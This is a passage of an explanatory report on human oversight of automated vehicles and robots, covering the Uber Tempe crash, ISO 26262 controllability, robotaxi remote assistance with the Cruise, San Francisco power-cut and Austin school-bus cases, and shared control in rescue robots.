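The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane. It also had no rule for predicting that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although operators often encountered people doing so.

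Several other choices by Uber had removed a safeguard that might have helped. According to NTSB, Uber had reversed or changed each of them when it resumed testing in December 2018:

| Choice before the crash | Safeguard it removed | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discard an object's track when its classification changes | Early prediction of its path | Keep the track |
| Suppress hard braking for one second, without an alert | The fastest automatic response, and a warning to the operator | No suppression |
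| Brake hard only if that would prevent the collision | A slower, less harmful impact | Brake hard even if a collision is unavoidable |
| Switch off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking | An independent backup | Leave both on |
| Use one operator instead of two | A second observer | Two operators |
| Rarely review video of operators | A check on phone use | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away |

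Uber had technical reasons for some of these choices. It suppressed braking because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It disabled Volvo's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. But both decisions relied on the operator, and Uber had weakened the measures that kept her attentive.

Removing the one-second suppression, the best-known detail of the crash, would have changed little by itself. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Even if braking had started at once, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. The brakes themselves could achieve about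 9 m/s². At that rate, with 0.2 seconds lost before they took hold, the impact speed would have been about 23 km/h.

Volvo's emergency braking would probably have done better still. In a simulation by Volvo, the braking started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy on a test track.

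After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not led to more false hard braking. But at the time Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop, so its finding is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph on the Tempe route.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure applies if the driver could first be expected to notice her when the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who needs 2 seconds to react would then have had almost no margin, though even a late response would have reduced the car's speed at impact.

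The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. That order is debatable. The NTSB also found in the same report that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and the operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She broke a clear rule against phone use, but a design that depends on constant attention needs a way to detect lapses. Uber had in-car cameras that could have revealed the habit, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her recordings.

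### When a driver's skill counts as a safety feature

Carmakers often rely on the driver in a more formal way. They rate hazards under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, using a method much like the risk graph for factory machines. The third factor in the rating is controllability, the likelihood that the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm when a fault occurs. Each hazard receives an automotive safety integrity level from A, the least demanding, to D, unless it scores low enough to need only ordinary quality management.

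Suppose a fault in the steering motor pulls a car towards the next lane at motorway speed. The result could be fatal, and motorway driving is common, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. The required level then depends on how many drivers can hold the car in its lane:

| Class | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Required level in this example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
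| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

Limiting the motor's force so that almost any driver can resist it may move the hazard from C3 to C1, which lowers the required integrity by two levels. A drop of just one level, from D to C, raises the target limit for dangerous random hardware failures from 0.01 to 0.1 per million hours. The design then relies on the driver's assumed response in place of some of the engineering. This is reasonable if drivers can respond as assumed, but otherwise the car has both a less dependable steering system and a driver who cannot correct it.

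Proving that drivers can cope with a fault is hard. A common test exposes 20 drivers to the fault and requires all of them to cope. But if only 86% of drivers could cope, all 20 would still pass about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result therefore isn't enough to establish with 95% confidence that even 90% of drivers can control the car, and it provides almost no information about the slowest 1%.

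In conditional automation, a driver who is allowed to read cannot be expected to resist a sudden pull on the steering, so the engineer should normally choose C3. If the car has no driver, C3 applies unless people outside the car can reliably get out of the way. The steering fault then needs level D, and the car also needs a second means of steering and braking to stop safely.

Even meeting level D of ISO 26262 would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the standard deals with malfunctions and the car's self-driving system reported none on that trip. The system suppressed braking because Uber had designed it to. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

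### The regulation adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-rules forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a broader framework for automated driving systems, which does not cover systems that only assist a driver. It consists of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, which is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a car produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that provides no such mutual recognition.

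The new rules require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They depend less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

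For handovers, this approach has a clear advantage over a universal number of seconds, because an authority can ask a manufacturer to justify the time it allows for its own warnings, roads and drivers, including slow ones. But the result depends on how well the authority can challenge the manufacturer's evidence. For example, a simulator test with twenty fast volunteers would be weak evidence that the time allowed is safe.

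Reports disagree about when the framework takes effect. WAM said about one month after adoption, while a UNECE official quoted by The Korea Herald expected January 2027. January is more plausible for the regulation under the 1958 agreement, because Regulation No. 157 was adopted on 24 June 2020 and, according to United Nations records, entered into force on 22 January 2021.

The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Passengers in such a vehicle cannot take over the driving, so it must complete every emergency response and safe stop without their help.

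## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

When a driverless taxi's software cannot reliably determine how to proceed, staff in a distant office may help. In remote assistance, they give information or advice while the vehicle controls its own steering and brakes. In remote driving, they steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle in real time. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in six cities in February 2026 and describes its remote staff as assistants.

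### What a Waymo assistant does

The car's software starts the exchange by contacting an assistance centre when a situation is ambiguous, such as when traffic cones could be closing either of two lanes. According to Waymo's 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, the software sometimes does this as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Assistants don't watch particular cars between requests, so nobody is watching for dangers that the car has missed.

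The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the exchange between car and assistant as mainly questions and answers, for example about which lane is closed by cones. The assistant can also mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path around an obstacle. The simplest jobs include checking whether the car is empty or clean.

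While the car waits for an assistant to answer, it stays in control and keeps updating its picture of the scene. Waymo claims in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an assistant answers. The street may have changed by the time an answer arrives, so the car checks the advice and can reject it. In one example that Waymo filmed, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

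About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The most experienced staff, all in the United States, handle collisions, the police and towing.

Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, and it cannot be worked out from the staffing figures. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each of the 70 assistants spent one minute on each request, together they could answer 4,200 an hour, or one for every 6 miles driven. This staffing would allow frequent help, though the true rate may be far lower.

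### Why an assistant cannot prevent a collision

The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and a remote assistant is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, which Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares to the blink of an eye. A full exchange takes longer, because the signal has to travel both ways and the assistant has to understand the scene before responding.

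Suppose a child runs in front of a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h). The table uses the same braking rate as the earlier example, 6 m/s², and the same 2 seconds for an attentive person to notice and decide. The total of 5 seconds for an assistant, who must first receive and read a request, is an assumption, because Waymo discloses only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

| What triggers the brakes | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop |
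|---|---|---|
| The car's own sensors | 0.2 seconds | 18 metres |
| A US assistant who is already watching | 2.3 seconds | 46 metres |
| An assistant abroad who is already watching | 2.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| An assistant who first has to read a request | 5 seconds | 82 metres |

Moving the remote assistant from the Philippines to Michigan shortens the car's stopping distance by less than 3 metres, while letting the car brake by itself shortens it by at least 28 metres. Waymo acknowledges in its letter that remote assistance is not designed for real-time collision avoidance.

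On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she crossed quickly from between two vehicles in front of the car, which was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The car braked on its own but still hit her, causing minor injuries. After the collision, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph, the car would have travelled about 17 metres before a brake command from even an attentive assistant could reach it.

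Some senior US staff can also move a stopped car. If it is partly blocking a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, they can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at fixed angles. At that speed the car covers 2 metres in 2.3 seconds, so a late stop command would matter much less. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. It also told him that it has no remote drivers, although choosing a car's steering angle and making it move forward is close to remote driving.

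### How other companies compare

Markey's staff questioned seven US companies and published the results in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines its figures with the companies' letters:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; creep a stopped car forward at 2 mph | US and Philippines | 150 (US) or 250 (abroad), median |
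| Tesla | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | US | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Advise | US | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Advise | US | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Advise | US | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Advise | US | 200 |
| Aurora (lorries) | Advise | US | Not disclosed |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, but Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

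Tesla is the exception in the table because its staff can take direct control of a car once other options have failed. They can do so only if the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla's reason is that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 mph, with the same delays as for Waymo's US staff, the car would need about 12 metres to stop for a hazard that only the operator had noticed. Tesla limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection first, but it did not tell Markey whether the car would still brake by itself for a pedestrian.

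Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that delay matters less in remote assistance because the car checks the advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the assistant's information was out of date. This claim is plausible when an assistant suggests a path and the car can detect a bicycle in it. It is less convincing when the car requests help because its sensor data is ambiguous, since it then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

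### Whether an assistant is a driver

Waymo says its assistants are not drivers, because they answer specific questions, never steer or brake in traffic, and the car can overrule them. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed an industry consortium's best practice for remote assistance. It also checked whether the work met the industry's definition of assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence of what the staff do, but critics dispute that definition.

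Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being "in charge" of driving is different from performing all of it. If an assistant tells a car the colour of a traffic light, he argues, the assistant has performed part of the driving task, because recognising the light is part of driving. Waymo had called the assistant's answer "just one additional input", but Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one computer input among many.

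He adds that Waymo's cars could arguably count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when they ask for help. That comparison is weaker, because a Waymo assistant does not watch the whole road as a Level 2 driver must. Answering one question is a much smaller job, even if a wrong answer can have serious consequences.

Whether a remote assistant is called a driver matters because a driver normally needs a licence that is valid where the car is, and a court can hold a driver responsible for a mistake. Koopman thinks the real question is whether the car and assistant are safe together. By that standard, a company should be able to show what happens when its assistant is wrong or slow, whatever it calls the job.

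### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then classified the accident as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

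Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, attributed the second movement to several technical errors. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the vehicle had hit her, and incorrectly determined its own position. It therefore kept moving instead of making an emergency stop.

The fault lay in the vehicle and its fallback. Pulling over is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. After a minor bump, this clears the lane for other traffic. In this case, pulling over was dangerous because the vehicle had misjudged the collision.

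A remote assistant could not have prevented the first impact, but might have prevented the dragging if the car had needed permission to move again. The car had already stopped, so waiting for someone to look at the video would have done little harm. The cameras might not have shown the woman under the car, but an assistant who had watched her disappear in front of it would have had good reason to keep it still. Waymo has not adopted such a rule for every collision. It says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting one, with or without confirmation from staff.

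California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors' internal discussions.

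### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog.

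Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests for remote assistance began to exceed the usual volume markedly at about 5 pm. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an assistant answered, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to the filing, 829 cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand.

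*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the emergency services, gives a less reassuring account. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At about 2:20 pm, well before the backlog that Waymo describes, firefighters at the substation that had caused the power cut had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Another Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

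A queue like this can grow quickly even if demand is only slightly too high. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes, even though each assistant works as quickly as before. The fan-out formula does not predict such a surge because it treats machines as independent, while a power cut gives many cars the same problem at once.

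The failure was therefore mainly in the queue and the fallback. Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistance centre, but a car at a dark intersection could still be connected and waiting for a reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact, though Waymo's explanation focuses on the backlog. Aurora (2026) described a simpler rule for its lorries. If an assistant does not respond, whatever the reason, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway.

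Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would produce different questions. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This works for any kind of surge, provided the company acts before cars are stuck. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman calling the episode an "operational management failure".

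Answering requests faster might not have been enough either. Smith wrote for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone might then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car and sees only its surroundings.

### The Austin school-bus cases

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly failed to stop, and the NTSB has established what a remote assistant told the car in one of those cases.

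On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

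The remote assistant gave a wrong answer, and the vehicle acted on it. The car had already stopped, which was correct, so the request for help made the outcome worse. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined why the assistant gave that answer or how heavily the software weighted it.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both explanations seem unlikely. The assistant worked in Michigan, while the Waymo staff whom Markey's office identified as lacking US licences were overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered.

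A stricter rule for accepting the answer might have helped. Suppose wrongly passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. By the earlier threshold formula, the car should go only if the chance that the bus is not loading is at least 99.9%. A single answer from someone who works through short requests all day may not be that reliable. The car could ask a second assistant when the first answer contradicts its reason for stopping, or wait until its own sensors no longer detect the lights and arms. Either would take time, but a stopped bus usually moves on soon.

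For most of the other known cases, no remote assistant's answer has been published. At least some involved a software fault, and better training for assistants would not help when a car proceeds without asking them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a school bus in Atlanta. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that a software problem contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The incidents continued, and School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district has counted at least 19. The NTSB is also investigating one from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving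 a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

### When a stopped car is in the way

A minimal risk condition is defined in terms of the vehicle. A robotaxi stopped at a dark intersection with its doors shut poses little danger to its passengers, but it can delay an ambulance whose patient needs help within minutes. On a fast road, a stopped car can also cause a collision. But the woman under the Cruise robotaxi needed it to stay still. No single rule, such as "stop at once" or "always clear the lane", is safe in all these situations, and the car may not be able to tell them apart.

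People at the scene can often intervene. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a driverless car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot reposition the car remotely, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each attempt takes time and occupies someone who should be dealing with the emergency. The problem predates the power cut. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* cites more than 60 fire department reports of incidents with Cruise or Waymo vehicles since the start of 2023, though some were minor.

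The procedure can be quick when somebody answers. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo in about 30 seconds. He then took nearly a minute to disengage the automatic driving and drive the car into a nearby parking garage while in contact with the company. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports these times, which came from Waymo. The whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

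That procedure relied on the company's staff being free to help. In a citywide emergency, crews need a phone line that someone answers immediately, and a way to disengage the car if nobody does. The override is harder to provide safely, because a thief or prankster could misuse an unlocked manual mode. Officers standing beside a stalled car also need the instructions at hand, but Culver City Police Department's *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a training bulletin, refers them to a guidebook kept in the watch commander's office. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers.

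Keeping cars away from emergencies would prevent much of this. During the power cut, San Francisco twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid a street where a building was on fire. A Waymo still blocked an emergency vehicle on its way there, and 21 minutes after the first message a dispatcher was on hold with the company. The city now wants regulators to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size, joint exercises, and data on where cars stop and for how long.

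### Rules on remote staff

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, which the California State Assembly (2026) describes as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Depending on their permit, manufacturers must report collisions, immobilised vehicles and certain system failures (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. New emergency-response duties began the same day (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*). Local officials can also restrict driverless cars' access to certain areas in an emergency (Rodriguez, *Driverless cars can now get citations*,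 2026).

The state also regulates some aspects of the assistants' work. Zoox's letter to Markey cites a California rule on training them, and Nuro wrote that the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the relevant permits. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more when a car needs outside help to proceed. Waymo voluntarily released its totals for the power cut but still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. San Francisco argues that information about stops on public roads should be public, because the city cannot plan for them without knowing where they happen.

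Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so companies decide for themselves how many assistants to employ, where they work, which driving licence they need and how much delay is acceptable. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a local licence, while the other companies generally require a US one. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox has additional training and reporting duties as a condition of a federal exemption for its vehicles. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill on their location and qualifications, communication delay and reporting.

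Rules on where remote assistants work or what licences they hold would probably not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, which came from an assistant in Michigan. A limit on transmission delay would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco, where cars waited minutes for an assistant to become free. A limit on how long a car may stay stopped in a traffic lane while awaiting an answer would address that problem more directly. So would mandatory reporting of the slowest responses, since an average of "a matter of seconds" can hide much longer waits on a single evening.

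In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes licensed operators responsible for overseeing journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. It leaves requirements on staffing, delay, location and qualifications to regulations and licence conditions. The Act also makes it a crime for an operator to give the government false safety information or withhold information it is required to provide, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's. The Law Commission of England and Wales was stricter about remote driving from abroad than US federal law. In 2023 it advised the government to prohibit the practice until international agreements are in place, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

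## Rescue robots

Fire services, bomb squads and nuclear emergency teams send robots into places that are too dangerous or too narrow for people. This work differs from the earlier cases in three ways, each of which is a reason to let the robot carry on alone. Someone under the rubble may die while the robot waits for instructions. A searching robot's actions usually endanger little besides the robot itself. And concrete, rock and distance often cut the radio link, so the supervisor may be unable to answer.

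That reasoning does not apply to acts that can injure someone. A robot that drives down the wrong corridor wastes a few minutes, but one that drags a beam out of a rubble pile may bring the pile down on the casualty. Opening the wrong valve can release gas or steam, and lifting an injured person badly can damage the spine. Because the consequences of the two kinds of error differ so much between these acts and searching, a single level of authority won't suit everything the robot does.

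Limits set in advance, such as a boundary, a maximum speed and a return time, work well for searching if the supervisor can also veto the robot's actions while the link lasts. Actions that could injure someone should require approval from a person with a current picture of the scene, so a robot out of contact should not begin them. A casualty who needs a valve closed must then wait until the link returns. Engineers could reduce such delays by approving specific actions beforehand, such as closing a named gas valve that they know is safe to shut.

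Even searching carries some risk. A heavy robot can run into a casualty hidden by dust, or break down and block the only passage.

### From joystick to shared control

Most rescue robots have little or no autonomy and depend on remote driving by joystick and camera, which roboticists call direct teleoperation. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, built robots with three further modes:

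| Mode | Who drives | What the robot does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tele | The person | Nothing |
| Safe | The person | Slows and stops before it hits an obstacle |
| Shared | The robot | Chooses its path, but yields for a while to the joystick |
| Autonomous | The robot | Carries out a whole task, such as searching an area |

In safe mode, the robot overrides the operator. As it approaches an obstacle, it slows down in small steps and stops about 5 centimetres away, regardless of the joystick input. The joystick vibrates if the operator keeps pushing it.

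*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) compared the safe and shared modes with 107 visitors to a science exhibition. They were aged 3 to 78, with an average age of 14, and none had operated a remote robot before. Without any practice, each had 60 seconds to find up to five objects, including two mannequins and a mock bomb, in an arena they could see only through the robot's sensors. Visitors found an average of 2.87 objects when the robot drove and 2.35 when they drove it themselves, a statistically significant difference. *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004), which appears to describe the same trial, adds that people did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

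One minute in a small arena is a modest test, and it favours a robot that needs no time to learn the controls. In a harder experiment, 20 teams of six people had to find three mannequins in a maze. Teams in shared mode took 467 seconds on average, compared with 641 in safe mode, and tried to drive into obstacles less often (16.8 times against 25.1). In each team, two people drove, two navigated and two operated the camera, so shared mode's advantage cannot have come only from relieving one overloaded operator.

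Shared control may also make results more consistent between operators. *Using mixed-initiative human-robot interaction to bound performance in a search task* reports that, in another INL experiment, shared control shortened the search for a simulated "dirty bomb" and narrowed the performance gap between participants, whatever their training. This consistency matters to emergency services because they have to work with whoever is on shift.

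### When either side can change the mode

Participants in INL's mode comparison had to stay in one mode. In practice, an operator may want to drive the robot through a doorway by hand and then let it cross an empty hall on its own. Under human initiative, only the operator can switch modes, while under mixed initiative the robot's software can switch too, so it can take over from a busy operator or hand back a task it is doing badly.

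Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, built and tested such a switcher. It compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose on a clean map. To ignore brief pauses, it smooths the shortfall:

*smoothed shortfall = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous smoothed shortfall*

The software caps the latest speed shortfall at 0.1 metres per second and treats a smoothed value of around 0.07 as large. A robot that comes to a sudden stop reaches that value after about 20 readings. The software then switches between joystick and autonomous driving, unless the robot is reversing, which usually means that someone is backing out of a tight spot. Chiou and colleagues chose the numbers by replaying earlier trials and matching the moments when people had switched by themselves.

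In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one zone, artificial sensor noise impaired the robot's own navigation. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which impaired the human driving. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, with stuffed toys as casualties: a meerkat was alive and a teddy bear was dead. Its 12 operators had to visit three search areas and mark casualties and hazards on a floor plan. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser, and one office had poor Wi-Fi. The average times to complete the drive were:

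| Who could switch modes | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | – | 366 seconds |
| The person | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| The person or the software | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |
| The software | 392 seconds | – |

In the simulation, people were 44 seconds faster with mixed initiative than with human initiative, and they rated the work as easier. They also finished the picture task as quickly as when it was their only task. But the human-initiative times came from the same people in the same arena seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

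The real-robot experiment rotated the order of the modes to remove that problem, and the advantage disappeared. Letting the person switch was clearly better than the joystick alone. Mixed initiative fell between them, and its time did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict for control between the operator and the software. An operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software would detect that the robot was making no progress towards its goal and take over, and the operator would take control back. The number of switches fits this explanation. With mixed initiative there were 15.1 switches per run, 3.4 by the software and 11.7 by the operator. Operators made 9.1 per run when only they could switch. Many of their extra switches probably reversed the software's. Runs in which the software intervened more often also took longer, though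 it may have intervened more with operators who were struggling.

INL had met the same problem. When its robot began freeing itself from tight spots without asking, video showed "a fight for control between robot and human", so INL made the robot ask first. If nobody answers, the robot needs to have been given permission in advance to take over. Chiou and colleagues mention that their switcher could serve as this kind of backup, but they did not test it.

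### What limited the operators in a nuclear exercise

The Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), which German nuclear companies founded in 1977 to respond to accidents, uses robots with no autonomous functions. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise at KHG's base in Karlsruhe, where researchers trained as operators.

The main task was to put a "radioactive" object the size of an AA battery into a shielded container. The operator drove a tracked robot to a closed door, hooked the handle with a wire loop and pulled the door open by moving the arm while reversing the robot. The robot then had to climb a ramp at the threshold, find the object, take the lid off the container and put the object inside. To get out, the operator repeated the steps in reverse. A second person drove a small camera robot that followed the first robot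 to provide an outside view. One working robot needed two operators, whereas fan-out refers to one operator controlling several robots.

The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed guidance from a team member standing beside the robot to bring it out safely, and nobody could stand there in a real radiation accident.

According to Chiou and colleagues, the operators were worn down by poor visibility and by the work of controlling the robot. The cameras had a narrow view, and in the warm-up task the light was poor and the picture lagged. The operators also had to move a many-jointed arm and a vehicle by hand while trying to work out where everything was. As they tired, they made more unnecessary movements. These findings come from the trainees' informal notes, not from measurements, and KHG's professionals would presumably have been faster. The findings still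 show how far the handling of dangerous objects lags behind searching.

KHG's staff and other responders want, above all, reliable robots that run on request and around the clock. They prefer modular machines with few extras that people can learn quickly. They are wary of autonomy that nobody has tested thoroughly, but professional operators at KHG told the researchers they would welcome autonomy if it were introduced gradually and a person stayed in charge. This favors human initiative, because the operator can try an autonomous function on an easy stretch and switch it off again.

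### One supervisor underground

The most demanding public test of robots beyond radio range was the Subterranean Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It ended in September 2021 with a final in a cavern in Kentucky. Each team sent a group of robots into an unknown course to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins representing survivors. One supervisor at the entrance worked with the robots and submitted reports of the objects found. A report scored a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position.

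Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe how a human supervised the robots of the team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team tied for the top score in the final and came second on the tie-break. The supervisor could drive a robot directly or set a point for it to reach, but the most effective method was "directed autonomy", in which the supervisor marked a region as more or less important and the robots divided the work among themselves by bidding for tasks.

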